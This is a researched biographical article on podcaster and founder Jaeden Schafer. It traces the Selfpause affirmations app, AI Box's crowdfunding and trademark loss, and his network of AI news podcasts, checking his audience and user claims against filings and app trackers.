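# Jaeden Schafer: entrepreneur and host of AI news podcasts

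## Education, marketing work and the Selfpause app, to 2022

Jaeden Schafer is a US-based marketer and startup founder. He hosts *AI Chat*, a frequent podcast on artificial intelligence news, and co-hosts *AI Hustle* with Jamie McCauley, a show about AI news and earning money with AI tools. He also runs AI Box, a company that offers access to many AI models and a tool for building small AI apps. He began podcasting in February 2023 to find users for AI Box, and the shows became better known than the product. Before that, he worked in marketing, taught it at a university and co-founded Selfpause, a phone app of recorded affirmations (short positive statements about oneself).

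### Where the information comes from

Most of what is public about Schafer's early career comes from Schafer himself. The most formal account is AI Box's *Form C*, the disclosure document that a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before crowdfunding money from the public. It lists the company's officers and their jobs over the past three years, its main owners, its cash and the risks to investors. The SEC does not vouch for this information, and AI Box had to say so near the front of the document. But investors can sue over material misstatements, so a founder has more reason to be careful in a Form C than in a podcast biography.

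Careful is not the same as exact. In AI Box's filing the third co-founder, Benjamin Pierson, is chief technology officer in one table and chief operating officer a page later. The filing also has an issue of 9.5 billion shares, at a company with about 11 million outstanding. (The price was $95, which at the stated par value buys 9.5 million, so somebody typed three zeros too many.)

AI Box describes its product there as a "no-code" app builder. No-code software lets people make a program by describing what they want or arranging blocks on a screen, without writing code.

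Interviews give Schafer's own words, usually in answer to friendly hosts. The most useful one for these years is a 2024 conversation on The Curious Advantage, a podcast by three business authors. Promotional biographies are the weakest evidence. me.sh's *Jaeden Schafer*, an undated profile, calls him the current CEO of AI Box near the top and its former CEO further down. Biographies also copy from one another, so a number that appears on three pages may come from a single source, and its meaning can change when it is copied. me.sh credits his podcasts with more than 2 million annual "listens", which Crowdability's *AI Box*, a write-up for small investors, changes to more than two million annual "listeners".

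Those claims are very different because of how podcasts are distributed. A podcaster uploads each episode to a hosting company, which keeps a feed, a file listing the show's episodes with their titles, descriptions, dates and audio addresses. Podcast apps check the feed, display new episodes and fetch the audio from the hosting company. The company counts plays or downloads, so one person who plays ten episodes adds ten listens. A publisher can also put the same episode in several feeds, in which case a count of listings overstates how many episodes the publisher has produced. Show pages drawn from feeds are good evidence of when Schafer appeared on a show and what he was promoting, but poor evidence that the promotional claims are true, since guests commonly supply their own biographies.

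App stores, and the companies that track them, are the nearest thing to an outside check on Selfpause.

### University and the marketing jobs

Schafer studied at Brigham Young University–Hawaii, a private university on Oahu. AI Box's Form C lists a B.A. in Business Management, dated 2019, while Crowdability says his bachelor's degree was in marketing. Schafer told The Curious Advantage that he had studied marketing and that his background was in it, and me.sh lists marketing, business administration and management together. The Form C is the better source for the degree's name because it gives a subject and a year in a table that investors were meant to rely on. A business degree that included a lot of marketing would explain the other versions.

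According to Crowdability, Schafer started in digital marketing at two travel companies. One was presumably Cheap Tickets Canada, where me.sh lists him as digital marketing manager. He then became chief marketing officer of Seek Spot, a media company that featured locally owned businesses. After that he worked as a marketing consultant at a firm listed on me.sh as Fiund Consulting. The me.sh profile also lists a social media job at the Willes Center for International Entrepreneurship.

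These jobs are undated. If he graduated in 2019 and Crowdability lists them in the right order, most of them must have overlapped with his studies, because the next job began in 2020. That job was at the Institute for Supply Management, a professional association for people who handle purchasing and suppliers. According to AI Box, he ran campaigns there as a marketing program manager from 2020 to 2021.

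Schafer held this job and ran Selfpause at the same time for about a year. Selfpause was in both major app stores by June 2020, and the Form C lists him as its chief executive from 2020. These dates contradict Crowdability, which places the founding of Selfpause after this job.

He also taught Advanced Digital Marketing at his old university. AI Box and me.sh both name the subject, but neither gives a year. In the 2024 interview, Schafer said he launched Selfpause "shortly afterwards", which would mean he was teaching by early 2020 at the latest. me.sh also says he brought "AI applications" into the classroom. This looks like a later addition, since neither Schafer nor AI Box mentions AI in connection with the course.

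### Selfpause as a library of recordings

Schafer told The Curious Advantage that he and Jillian Schafer came up with Selfpause in college, where she was studying computer science. He had been making personalized affirmations, and according to LYT Yoga's *Speak Kindly to Yourself Through Words of Affirmation with Jaeden Schafer* (2022), the two combined his recordings with her programming background to make the app.

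Biographies he used as a guest on the Balancing Wellness Podcast and the Mindful Multifamily Show (2022) date Selfpause's founding to 2019. The Form C lists both co-founders at Selfpause from 2020. Both dates can be right, because a Form C requires information about only the last three years and AI Box prepared this one in late 2023, so the table did not need to cover the years before 2020. Every account is consistent with an idea from student days, a founding in 2019 and a first release in June 2020.

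Sources also disagree about who ran Selfpause. AI Box's Form C lists Jaeden as chief executive and Jillian as chief product officer, while Crowdability gives her both titles. Evidence from the time favors the Form C. LYT Yoga introduced Jaeden as CEO in March 2022, and a customer wrote in an App Store review, updated in August 2021, that the CEO, "Jaeden", got in touch after a paid upgrade failed to unlock anything. The app worked after a few days of emails, and he offered the customer a lifetime membership.

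AppFollow's *Selfpause*, a copy of the Android store listing as of 25 November 2022, describes an app for playing and recording affirmations. Users picked a category, such as "Millionaire Mindset", "Marathon training" or "Overcoming Panic Attacks", and played a recorded track of affirmations on that theme, with optional background music or soundscapes. They could also write affirmations, record them in their own voice, and file and replay them. The app sent daily reminders and had no ads, and a subscription unlocked the categories that were not free. By mid-2024, the App Store page listed monthly plans at $6.49 and $14.49 and annual plans from $29.99 to $59.99.

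The size of the library is unclear. The 2022 Android listing advertises over a hundred hours of guided recordings, while an older iPhone description, also kept by AppFollow, advertises over a hundred tracks. One App Store reviewer liked that the tracks were only five minutes each, and a hundred tracks of that length would total a little over eight hours.

Selfpause's marketing mixed self-help with the language of science. The Android text invokes the "law of attraction", the belief that thinking about something helps bring it about, and the iPhone text describes how users "rewire their brains". The Balancing Wellness biography describes Selfpause as working with some of the sharpest minds in psychology but names none of them, which is thin support for an app with tracks on depression and panic attacks.

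### Streaming, guest slots and what he took into podcasting

Schafer also released affirmations on music services. His Balancing Wellness biography calls him the "#1 positive affirmation artist on Spotify and Apple Music", with more than 20 million streams. It does not name the chart behind the ranking, and the total appears to be his own figure. The total is plausible because affirmations are made for repetition, and about 55,000 listeners playing one short track every morning could generate 20 million streams in a year. Because it counts plays, it gives little indication of how many people heard him.

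In early 2022 Schafer appeared on other people's podcasts to find listeners for Selfpause. He was on the Mindful Multifamily Show, a property investor's podcast, on 26 January. On 7 February he spent 67 minutes on Conversations for Yoga Teachers, in an episode titled *Meet Jaeden Schafer* (2022), and the episode notes end with where to download the app. He appeared on LYT Yoga on 25 March. Selfpause had tracks for both property investors and yoga teachers, and "Investor Mindset" was one of its categories.

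He used much of this experience in AI podcasting. He already knew how to make many short spoken recordings and how to reach another host's audience. Equipment seems to have mattered less. He told The Curious Advantage that he began his podcast with a $20 microphone from Amazon and ran every episode through Adobe's audio-enhancement software to make it sound professional.

The clearest habit Schafer carried forward from this period is making media to promote a product. Guest interviews promoted the Selfpause affirmations app, and a 2023 podcast was meant to promote AI Box. Affirmation podcasts on Audible (2026) were still promoting Selfpause in February and March 2026, with five-minute episodes that linked to the app in their notes.

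### The AI life coach and the user counts

Selfpause's Android listing of 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, did not mention AI. By 15 October 2023, the app was named "Selfpause: AI Life Coach" in AppFollow's copy of the listing, and the description began with a chatbot. The change came between those dates, while Schafer was also starting AI Box. Users could now type to a "virtual friend" that offered encouragement, pointed out negative patterns of thought and suggested affirmations to counter them. The app still had its recordings, which were now described below the chatbot.

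Selfpause launched in 2020 as an audio app, but later accounts describe it as an AI product from the start. In 2024 Schafer said on The Curious Advantage that he had "launched a AI life coach", and AI Box's Form C states that he built Selfpause into the "#1 AI life coach app for positive affirmations", again without naming a chart. The Android version had 1,203 ratings in November 2022, 1,262 in October 2023 and about 1,310 by June 2026. More than nine in ten of these came before the chatbot was added. Ratings are only a rough guide to when people downloaded the app, because people do not rate apps at a constant rate, but it would be surprising if most downloads had come after the chatbot.

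In late 2023, AI Box told investors that Selfpause had "over 120,000" users, a figure me.sh repeats. Schafer said over 130,000 in 2024. The *Selfpause* page on AppGoblin, an independent app tracker, put the Android version at 114,100 installs in June 2026 and estimated another 19,200 for the iPhone version. The total, about 133,000 installs, is close to Schafer's 2024 figure for users.

Schafer's figures may match the install counts a little too closely. A year earlier, in June 2025, the Android count was 107,300, so the total including every iPhone install was at most about 126,500. That is around 3 percent below the number Schafer gave in 2024, but the tracker is not precise enough for so small a gap to mean much. One AppGoblin snapshot from 2026 shows the Android app losing 41,486 installs in a week, which is impossible for a running total. Schafer's figures are about the right size if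 "user" means anyone who ever installed the app.

AppGoblin estimates that in mid-2026 Selfpause had 14,500 monthly active users on Android and 1,400 on iPhone, about 12 percent of installs, with revenue under $10,000 a month on each platform. Its average rating was 4.61 out of 5 stars from 384 people on iPhone and 4.11 on Android, where 16 percent of raters gave it one star.

### The 2025 relaunch

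Selfpause also had a newsletter, which went out every weekday in late December 2023, including Christmas Day. Each issue discussed a psychology or health study, on topics such as burnout among British health workers, the effects of meditation and relapse in schizophrenia. Selfpause's archive page *Jaeden Schafer* shows a 22-month gap after the issue of 29 December 2023 and names Schafer as the author of every post. By July 2026 a second archive page, Selfpause's *Jill Schafer*, listed Jillian as the author of the same posts and of new ones, so the bylines don't reliably show who wrote them.

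The first issue after the gap, on 30 October 2025, announced an "all-new Selfpause experience". Selfpause (2025) promised that the AI coach would now save conversations and resume them later, and that a better model, upgraded with help from certified life coaches, would read emotional tone more accurately. In support, it cited research on expressive writing, in which people write about their own feelings; this research does not test a chatbot. Any user could get a free year by emailing a screenshot of their account page before midnight Eastern time on 6 November. The offer did not lead to a surge in installs. The Android app added about 6,800 installs in the twelve months to June 2026, which included the relaunch, and the rate had fallen to about 290 a month by the end of that period.

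## Founding AI Box and starting the podcasts, December 2022 to February 2024

AI Box, Inc. became a Delaware corporation on 12 December 2022, twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its founders were Jaeden Schafer, Jillian Schafer and Benjamin Pierson, a friend who wrote software. Jaeden became chief executive and chairman, and Pierson took charge of the technology. Jaeden told The Curious Advantage that he did not know how to code.

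Three days after incorporation, the founders bought 9.5 million shares for $95. Jaeden Schafer and Pierson each held 3.8 million. AI Box's Form C had to name only owners of at least 20 percent, but the remaining 1.9 million shares must have gone to Jillian Schafer, the only other co-founder.

### The idea

Schafer said in the same interview that after ChatGPT came out, he was thinking of ten new AI tools a day. He and Jillian Schafer talked them over and asked Pierson which ones were technically possible. They soon had far more ideas than they could build, so they decided to make a platform where anyone could build such tools.

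A user would link several AI models, add the prompts (the written instructions for each model) and save the sequence as a tool. Schafer gave his weekly newsletter as an example. He would upload a few articles, ChatGPT would summarize them, the image generator DALL-E would illustrate them, and another model could read the text aloud. AI Box would then send the finished issue to his publishing service. He could also put the tool on AI Box's marketplace and collect a royalty whenever somebody used it.

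These tools would work with models from more than one supplier. In Hubtas' *Real Intelligence with AI Box*, an interview for crowdfunding investors, Schafer said that a user could instantly swap ChatGPT for Claude, a rival model from Anthropic. He was speaking just after a bad weekend for OpenAI, presumably the one in November 2023 after its board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Schafer's accounts of when the idea came to him don't quite agree. In *AI Box Launches $1.2M Crowdfunding Round*, a letter to subscribers of 31 October 2023, he dated it to "earlier this year", after he had launched some AI tools on Selfpause. But AI Box existed before 2023 began. Selfpause's Android listing did not mention AI on 25 November 2022, so by the letter's order of events, the Selfpause tools, the flood of ideas and the incorporation would all have to fit into 17 days. More likely, the founders set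 up a company with a loose plan in the first excitement over ChatGPT and settled on the app builder later.

They planned to charge by subscription. Crowdability lists prices from $15 to more than $2,000 a month, an expected average of $78 per premium user, and forecast revenue of $20 million in the first year after a 2025 launch. Reaching that revenue at $78 a month would take about 21,400 subscribers for the full year, and the waitlist at the time had 2,500 names.

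### Starting *AI Chat*

Schafer began podcasting in February 2023 to find users for AI Box. The company had no usable product yet, but listeners could join the waitlist. He started with a cheap microphone and Adobe software, and has also described using AutoPod, a program that edits podcasts automatically, and ChatGPT for episode descriptions.

*AI Chat* mixed news episodes with interviews of AI executives and investors. For the news, Schafer relied on speed. He followed AI companies, their founders and individual researchers on Twitter, and when he needed a quick summary of an article, he pasted it into ChatGPT and asked for ten bullet points. On a big story, he might start recording ten minutes after seeing a post and publish within twenty. When OpenAI announced Sora, its video generator, in February 2024, he was driving to an appointment. He turned around, recorded an episode and arrived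 about an hour late.

Working this fast led to mistakes. In December 2023, Schafer devoted an episode to a Google video in which the company's Gemini model seemed to watch and talk with a person live. He issued a correction after learning that Google had edited the conversation together. He said he then began telling listeners when he was repeating a company's claim about a product he had not tried.

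By late October 2023, Schafer was claiming more than a million listens. Republic, the crowdfunding site that hosted AI Box's campaign, also carried the company's figure of 100,000 monthly listeners. In its newsletter of 21 February 2024, AI Box (2024) put the show's downloads for 2023 at 2.1 million. If the October figure was up to date, *AI Chat* got roughly as many plays in the last two months of the year as in the nine before. That growth is rapid but believable for a frequent news show, since 100,000 listeners would each have played between five and six episodes a month in those last two months. All these figures come from Schafer or his company.

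### *AI Hustle* and Jamie McCauley

Schafer started a second show, *AI Hustle*, with Jamie McCauley a few months after the first. The podcast directory Pod Engine lists it as publishing since "6/7/2023", which probably means 7 June because the show is American. That date covers only the feed the directory tracks, so it would miss any earlier episodes in another feed.

Schafer and McCauley's podcast *AI Hustle: Make Money with AI* (2023) is described as a weekly show with AI news, tools for a side business and conversations with entrepreneurs who earn money with AI's help. However, Apple Podcasts lists about 1,000 episodes between 2023 and 2026, which is more than five a week. News made up much of the show, at least later on. In April 2025, the hosts covered Amazon's video generator, a $40 billion funding round at OpenAI and a Tinder game that scores people's flirting.

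McCauley appears to be an equal partner in *AI Hustle*, since Apple Podcasts credits both hosts as creators and copyright holders. The Form C does not list McCauley as a founder, officer or major owner of AI Box, but the show promoted the company with a link to its waitlist in the episode notes.

### AI Box before the raise

AI Box was short of money by the fall of 2023. On 1 January it had sold 1,676,475 new shares for $100,000 under Regulation S, a rule for sales to buyers outside the United States. By 30 September it had about $17,500 left. The company estimated in its Form C that this would last about four months, which looks optimistic. If the January sale was the company's only income, it had been spending about $9,200 a month, and at that rate the money would last less than two months.

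The outside accountant warned that AI Box might not be able to stay in business. Investors had little financial information to examine, because the accountant had reviewed statements for only one day, 12 December 2022, when the company was incorporated and had no assets, debts or revenue.

AI Box had no employees. Its Republic page introduced nine people and mentioned six others, so contractors, advisers and the founders were presumably doing the work. The company also had no product on sale, although a stock phrase in its Form C describes it as selling products over the internet throughout the United States.

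AI Box had a demo, but descriptions of how complete it was differ. Schafer called it "fully functional" in his letter, while the Form C lists fully developing a working demo among the uses for the new money. The pitch also advertised "patent pending" technology, referring to a provisional application filed on 30 September 2023, a month before the launch. A provisional application reserves a filing date for a year, but the patent office does not examine it, so it is not evidence that an invention is new.

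### What investors were buying

Schafer announced the campaign on 31 October 2023. AI Box had until 27 February 2024 to raise at least $50,000, or Republic would return everyone's money. The company could accept up to $1,235,000, and the smallest investment was $150.

Investors bought a Crowd SAFE, a crowdfunding version of the "simple agreement for future equity", under which an investor pays now and may receive shares later. AI Box's version could convert into shares when the company next sold at least $1 million of stock, but AI Box could decline to convert it and leave the agreement running. If somebody bought the company or it went public, investors could choose between shares and their money back, as far as the company had the cash. If none of this happened, they might hold the agreement forever. It paid no dividends and carried no vote. If it converted into voting shares, a representative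 would vote them as AI Box's chief executive, then Schafer, directed.

The agreement also had a valuation cap, the highest company value at which an investor's money converts into shares. The cap was $8.5 million for the first $250,000 invested and $10 million for the rest. If the next investors valued AI Box above the cap, the crowdfunding investors would pay less per share than the new investors. Otherwise, everyone would pay the same price.

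The table shows what $1,000 would buy in several cases, based on the 11,176,475 shares that existed in October 2023. It excludes the relatively few shares that the SAFEs would add.

| Purchase | Price per share | Shares for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share sale, January 2023 | $0.06 | 16,765 |
| Crowd SAFE, if the next round values AI Box at $2 million | $0.18 | 5,588 |
| Crowd SAFE with $8.5 million cap, if the next round is at $20 million | $0.76 | 1,315 |
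| Crowd SAFE with $10 million cap, if the next round is at $20 million | $0.89 | 1,118 |
| New investor in the $20 million round | $1.79 | 559 |

The January buyers paid $100,000 for 15 percent of AI Box, which implies a value of about $667,000. Ten months later the main cap was $10 million, 15 times as much, but nobody had bought shares at that valuation. The company chooses the cap, which only limits the price in a future deal, so the higher figure does not show that AI Box had become 15 times more valuable. In the Form C, AI Box called the price of its securities arbitrary and gave no assurance that the cap was reasonable, and Republic did not value the company.

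Schafer nevertheless presented the cap as a valuation, listing "Valuation: $10M" in his letter and using the same language in an email to prospective investors. This is common startup shorthand, but it can mislead people new to SAFEs. They may read a high figure as a sign of the company's success, when a higher cap is worse for investors because it protects them only if the company becomes worth more than the cap.

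The January price is also an imperfect guide, because it came from one small sale less than three weeks after incorporation. By October AI Box had a demo, a waitlist and a popular podcast, so some increase was reasonable, but the new investors were still getting much worse terms. At the caps, the $392,162 that Republic eventually reported would convert into about 4 percent of the company.

### What the campaign raised

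In his letter, Schafer reported $177,000 in the campaign's first 12 hours, though in a tweet he called the same figure "raised/reserved". Weeks earlier, Republic had put up a listing where people could reserve an investment without paying. Schafer had also emailed people who had shown interest early, offering them the lower cap before he announced the raise to his podcast audience. Some of the money was probably lined up before launch day, and investors could still back out.

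As the deadline approached, AI Box reported on 21 February 2024 that it had raised more than $420,000. By 25 February it had $481,000 from more than 460 investors. Both figures included money raised outside Republic. The campaign closed on 28 February, and Republic's final count was $392,162 from 525 investors, an average of about $750 each. Republic's 7 percent fee would leave AI Box about $365,000.

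Later in 2024, Schafer told The Curious Advantage that the company had raised "a little over $600,000" through crowdfunding, over $200,000 more than Republic's final total of $392,162. Private investments probably explain much of the difference. At least $89,000 of the $481,000 must have come from outside Republic, because the site's total was that much lower, and the Form C allowed a separate private raise of up to $5 million. Schafer may also have included the $100,000 from January 2023, which Republic's page counted as money already raised. Republic's total is the best figure for the crowdfunding itself.

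Schafer also said he had raised the money "just via my podcast". That overstated the podcast's role, since he had also emailed investors directly, promoted the raise in his newsletter and had a listing that Republic's own users could see. But the podcast was central to the pitch, which listed *AI Chat*'s audience first, ahead of the waitlist, as evidence that AI Box was gaining ground. Schafer also made an episode about the raise, which Chartable's *Unveiling My AI Box Crowdfunding* lists with an investment link in the notes. Fundraising through podcasts was one of the advertised topics when he appeared on The Inflection Podcast's *AI Innovation and Podcast Growth Hacking* (2024) that May. Even if every Republic investor had been a listener, they would have made up only about half a percent of the 100,000 monthly listeners he claimed.

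AI Box also rewarded investors with access to the podcast. Anyone who invested $5,000 would get an ad on *AI Chat*, and anyone who invested $10,000 would also get an interview. Republic's page does not show whether anyone claimed these rewards. If an investor did appear as a guest on his news show, listeners would need Schafer to tell them about the investment.

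## More podcasts and AI Box's public launch, 2024 to 2026

On 25 March 2024, a month after the crowdfunding closed, Schafer announced a podcast studio in Mesa, Arizona, that would have three themed sets and serve both beginners and established podcasters. According to Podcast Studio Network's *Top AI Podcaster Launches In-Person Podcast Studio in Mesa Arizona* (2024), a press release with Schafer as its contact, he had "over a dozen podcasts" in his network. AI Box opened to the public almost 18 months later.

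### How he made a news episode

Much of the work behind Schafer's 20-minute news episodes was choosing whom to follow on X, formerly Twitter. He told The Curious Advantage in 2024 that he would look up the top 100 AI companies, add perhaps 20 newer ones, and follow them and their founders. Then he watched whose posts they shared, which led him to employees who wrote about their own work, including an Nvidia researcher and people at xAI. He suggested keeping a separate account so that the feed would show mostly these posts.

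When a story broke, he could get a quick summary from ChatGPT or Perplexity, an AI search engine that gives links with its answers. He also read people's comments about the story and said he never relied on a news article alone. For video interviews, he used Nvidia software that alters the speaker's eyes, so he seemed to look at the camera while reading questions off his monitor.

He did not mention calling the company or asking an outside expert. The people he followed most closely were often announcing their own products, and Google's edited Gemini video of December 2023 misled him in this way. Schafer called his error an honest mistake and said every influencer had made it. If so, following more influencers would not have helped him.

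After the correction, he labeled company claims and promised to report back once he had tried the product. He said he had become more skeptical of announcements in general because companies with billions of dollars at stake have reason to exaggerate. Labeling a claim's source helps listeners judge it, but false claims can still air.

The written notes for later episodes also show signs of haste. Notes on Audible from January 2026 misspell the name of Microsoft's Maia 200 chip as "Maya 200". Notes from February 2025 in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Applied* misspell the name of Mira Murati, the founder of Thinking Machines Lab, as "Mir Moradi" and, a few lines later, "Miriam Moradi". These look like automatic transcription errors that nobody corrected.

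### *AI Applied* and the other shows

Schafer hosts *AI Applied*, a show about AI news and ways to use AI at work, with Conor Grennan, who also sells AI courses. Apple Podcasts credits both men as creators and copyright holders. They describe the show as weekly, but they released 12 episodes in February 2025, including an interview with Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind. Schafer presented some later episodes alone.

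Schafer and Grennan also host *AI in Faith*, a podcast about how Christians should think about AI. On 6 June 2026, they discussed a new Vatican document on AI's risks and potential.

*The Jaeden Schafer Podcast* covers technology, startups and the creator economy (the business of making things for an online audience). Schafer's *Founder Built* is billed as a mix of stories about company founders and news about AI and business. His episodes also appear in feeds without his name in the title, such as *AI Finance* and *In Machines We Trust AI*.

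| Feed | Hosts named | Episodes listed | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jaeden Schafer Podcast | Schafer | 825 | June 2026 |
| Founder Built | Schafer | 714 | June 2026 |
| AI Applied | Schafer and Grennan | 694 | December 2025 |
| In Machines We Trust AI | None | 644 | January 2026 |
| AI in Faith | Schafer and Grennan | 11 | June 2026 |

These totals vary by source. Apple listed 493 episodes of *AI Applied* in 2025, about 200 fewer than MyPodcastData. Schafer's own list of shows, in the notes to a 2026 episode of *The Jaeden Schafer Podcast*, is much shorter than a list of feeds. It links to four shows: *AI Chat*, *AI Hustle*, *AI Applied* and *AI in Faith*. That list is probably the best guide to how many distinct shows he was making.

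### One recording, several feeds

On 26 January 2026, Schafer released an episode about HumansAnd, a startup that had raised $480 million to build AI for human collaboration. Audible carried it under *AI Finance*. AI Breakdown has an episode with the same title, *HumansAnd Raises $480M Seed Round to Build AI for Human Collaboration*, the same description and the same links to Schafer's products.

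His conversations with McCauley also appeared across different podcast feeds. On 27 January, *AI Finance* included their episode about "micro apps", small programs that people make for themselves. In the last days of the month, Play Podcasts listed their discussion of Clawdbot, an AI program that carries out tasks on a user's own devices, under *In Machines we Trust*, a separate feed from the almost identically named one in the table. That spring, an episode about Uber's AI spending and the Pope appeared in both *The Jaeden Schafer Podcast* and *Artificial Intelligence: Educational AI News*.

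Sometimes a recording appears twice in the same feed. *AI Applied* released episodes about Meta's facial recognition on 17 and 19 March 2025. Their titles differ, but both episodes last 13 minutes and 26 seconds and have the same chapters at the same times.

So adding up the episodes in the table would count some recordings more than once. MyPodcastData's *In Machines We Trust AI* counts 56,934 "shares" of AI Box's web address in episode descriptions across podcasts. If Schafer had made five new episodes every day from February 2023 to the end of 2026, he would have about 7,000, and each would still need to appear about eight times to produce that many links. The estimate is rough because MyPodcastData does not explain exactly how it counts shares, but a handful of shows could not have produced a total that large without heavy repetition.

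Repeating episodes across feeds affects audience figures differently. If one person plays the HumansAnd episode in *AI Finance* and another plays it in *AI Breakdown*, those are two real listens. But someone who follows both feeds may download the same recording twice, and adding up the feeds' audiences would count that person twice.

Schafer has an obvious reason to run extra feeds, since each one gives people another chance to find him in a podcast app. He discussed building a media network in a May 2024 interview with The Inflection Podcast. Some of the feeds may have found few listeners, though. In January 2026, In Machines We Trust AI had 13 followers on Podbean, a podcast app and hosting service, after 644 episodes. That count excludes listeners on Apple Podcasts and Spotify, but MyPodcastData had no recent chart rankings for the feed on either.

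### How many people listened

Schafer's interview with The Curious Advantage included three different audience figures. A host introduced his podcasts as having more than 2 million annual "listens", and Schafer then said the podcast had "over two and a half million listens". Later the host, apparently reading from a biography, said more than 2 million annual "listeners". The Inflection Podcast also used "listeners" that May.

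The first two figures could both be right. Schafer's company had reported 2.1 million downloads of *AI Chat* for 2023, so 2.5 million could be the running total a few months later. But that would mean a sharp slowdown. His earlier figures imply about a million plays in the last two months of 2023, while the 2.5 million total leaves only about 400,000 for the first months of 2024. He said "over" 2.5 million, though, and may have been quoting an old number.

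Two million listeners is much harder to believe. AI Box claimed 100,000 monthly listeners in late 2023. At that level, even a completely new audience every month would total only 1.2 million people in a year. More likely, somebody changed "listens" to "listeners" and the biography spread.

No independent measurement of *AI Chat*'s audience seems to be public. Apple Podcasts shows ratings and episode totals but not downloads, and Schafer's hosting companies do not publish his numbers. The 2024 press release calls *AI Chat* a top 10 business news podcast without naming the chart, the country or the date. In 2026, his newsletter biography still described him as the host of three "top ranked" AI podcasts.

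### The dispute over the name

On 31 August 2024, AI Box applied to register its name as a US trademark. Around that fall, Schafer told his audience about a cease-and-desist letter from Box, the cloud storage company. In his episode notes on Chartable, he described a small team facing a billion-dollar public company that was "trying to squash us", and asked listeners for advice and support.

Box appeared to have a strong case. Gleanmark's *Box, Inc. (P) vs AI Box, Inc. (D)*, a record of the trademark proceeding, lists five registrations that Box relied on. One is for the word "Box" in stylized letters, which the company had used since 2011, and another is for "Box AI". AI Box was incorporated five months before Box applied for the "Box AI" registration, so Schafer could argue that his company had the combination first, but that argument would not have addressed the older registration.

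AI Box's application also gave 12 December 2022 as the date the company first used the name for its services. The company incorporated that day and had nothing for customers to use. Box could have challenged the date but never needed to.

On 1 October 2025, Box filed an opposition with the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the part of the US Patent and Trademark Office that hears such disputes. AI Box apparently did not answer, and the Board sent a notice of default on 11 December. The Board ruled for Box by default on 11 February 2026, so it did not need to decide whether customers would confuse the two names.

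AI Box asked the Board to undo the default judgment on 10 March and changed its correspondence address the same day. The docket entries don't include a reason, but a missed notice could explain both filings. In September 2026, Docket Alarm, a service that tracks legal proceedings, still listed the application as abandoned.

AI Box lost this case and did not get the registration it wanted, but the Board cannot stop a company from using a name. Box would have to go to court for that. AI Box was still advertising under the name in June 2026.

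### The app builder opens

Schafer told The Curious Advantage in 2024 that AI Box would be "launching soon". AI Box announced its public beta on 15 September 2025, according to its newsletter archive. The company's crowdfunding investors had by then waited more than 18 months.

Under the original plan, users would have linked the models themselves. In his launch letter, Schafer said users of the builder could now describe the tool they wanted, and an AI system would choose the models and build the logic and interface. His first example was again a newsletter generator.

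Schafer demonstrated a tool in a launch episode of *AI Chat*. The notes to *The AI Box App Builder IS FINALLY HERE!* describe a "Playground" where people could use different models and build tools by dragging and dropping parts. He linked several models, much as in his earlier newsletter example, and customized the output. A user could run the finished tool again for the next issue, which saves the most effort for people who repeat the same job every week, as Schafer did with his newsletter.

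AI Box launched without its promised marketplace. According to the launch letter, the marketplace was "coming next" and tools would be private until then. By March 2026, SourceForge's *AI Box*, an entry in a software directory, advertised "thousands of powerful AI apps and tools" on the marketplace. That reads like promotional copy written before the product existed, and the entry had no user reviews. Schafer's episode notes through June 2026 promote access to models and do not mention a marketplace. The marketplace may have opened quietly, but there is no good evidence that it did.

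### Prices and the $20 million forecast

By 24 October 2025, the show notes for *AI Applied* advertised more than 40 AI models for $20, presumably a month, the same price as ChatGPT's standard paid plan. The offer was the same in late January 2026.

The price then fell by more than half, and an early 2026 episode of In Machines We Trust AI advertises the same 40-plus models for $8.99. In March, Audible's notes for the episode *Claude Co-Work can now Control Your Computer* offered more than 70 models at that price, and by 2 June No Priors AI, another feed with Schafer's links, was advertising more than 80.

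Customers got more models for less money, but the lower prices made AI Box's forecast of $20 million in first-year revenue much harder to reach. The forecast was based on premium users paying an average of $78 a month. At $20 a month, AI Box would need about 83,000 subscribers for the full year. At $8.99, it would need about 185,000, which is more people than had ever installed Selfpause and more than the 100,000 monthly listeners Schafer claimed in 2023. It could need fewer if it also sold expensive business plans.

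The first year ended in September 2026, and AI Box does not appear to have published its revenue. It almost certainly missed the forecast. A company on course for $20 million would have little reason to cut its main advertised price by 55 percent within six months of launch, although a cut can be a sensible way to attract more customers. AI Box also pays for its users' access to other companies' models, so heavy use could leave it very little of each $8.99.

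The standard advertisement had also changed. It now promoted a cheap way to use many models and no longer included the app builder, which had been the reason for starting the company.

### What the shows sell

AI Box is the product advertised most often in Schafer's episode notes, and it also comes up in the recordings. For example, a January 2026 episode about Google's free practice tests for the SAT, the US college admission exam, begins with a chapter named "Intro & AIbox.ai Plug". The chapter is listed as two minutes long, but the listed times run past the end of the episode, so they can't be exact.

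The notes usually link to the paid *AI Hustle* community on Skool, a website for online groups and courses. By spring 2026, Schafer was promoting it with the line "How I Grow and Scale My Business with AI". He had also launched a podcasting course, which he said took more than three months to build. Chartable's *I'm Launching a Podcasting Course! AI to Supercharge Your Podcast* includes a code for 15 percent off in the first week. *AI Applied* also promotes Grennan's course and newsletter. One listener wrote in an August 2024 review that they had already bought his upcoming course.

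Schafer can also earn money from advertisers. Art19 and Acast, which host his feeds, sell podcast advertising, but his income from it is not public. His episodes also promote the AI Chat Daily newsletter, which lets him reach subscribers without depending on a podcast app.

In 2024, Schafer told The Curious Advantage that he had no financial incentive to hype a particular company. He said neither Nvidia nor Google sponsored him, though he joked that he would not refuse their sponsorship. This may well have been true of sponsors, but he was already running a company whose product depended on models from OpenAI and other suppliers, and he was about to sell access to those models.

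That gives him more reason to make AI in general sound useful and urgent than to favor one supplier. It also makes him a competitor of the companies he covers. On 22 January 2026, he and McCauley discussed OpenAI's plan to show ads to ChatGPT's free users and those on its cheaper paid plan, and the episode's notes included AI Box as another place to use AI models. The episode's description is fairly positive about the ads, so there is no sign that he slanted it to win customers. Still, listeners need to know about his interest in AI Box, and the usual line in the notes, "Get the top 40+ AI Models for $20 at AI Box", leaves out that he runs the company.

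### Projects in 2026

Schafer was still adding projects in the spring of 2026, including Learn of Christ, a Bible study website. *The Jaeden Schafer Podcast* calls it his latest "vibe coded" project, meaning that he described what he wanted and an AI system wrote the code. *AI in Faith* was still new that June, with only 11 episodes. On *AI Applied*, which was also still running, Schafer and Grennan covered the search engine DuckDuckGo's appeal to people who want results without AI.

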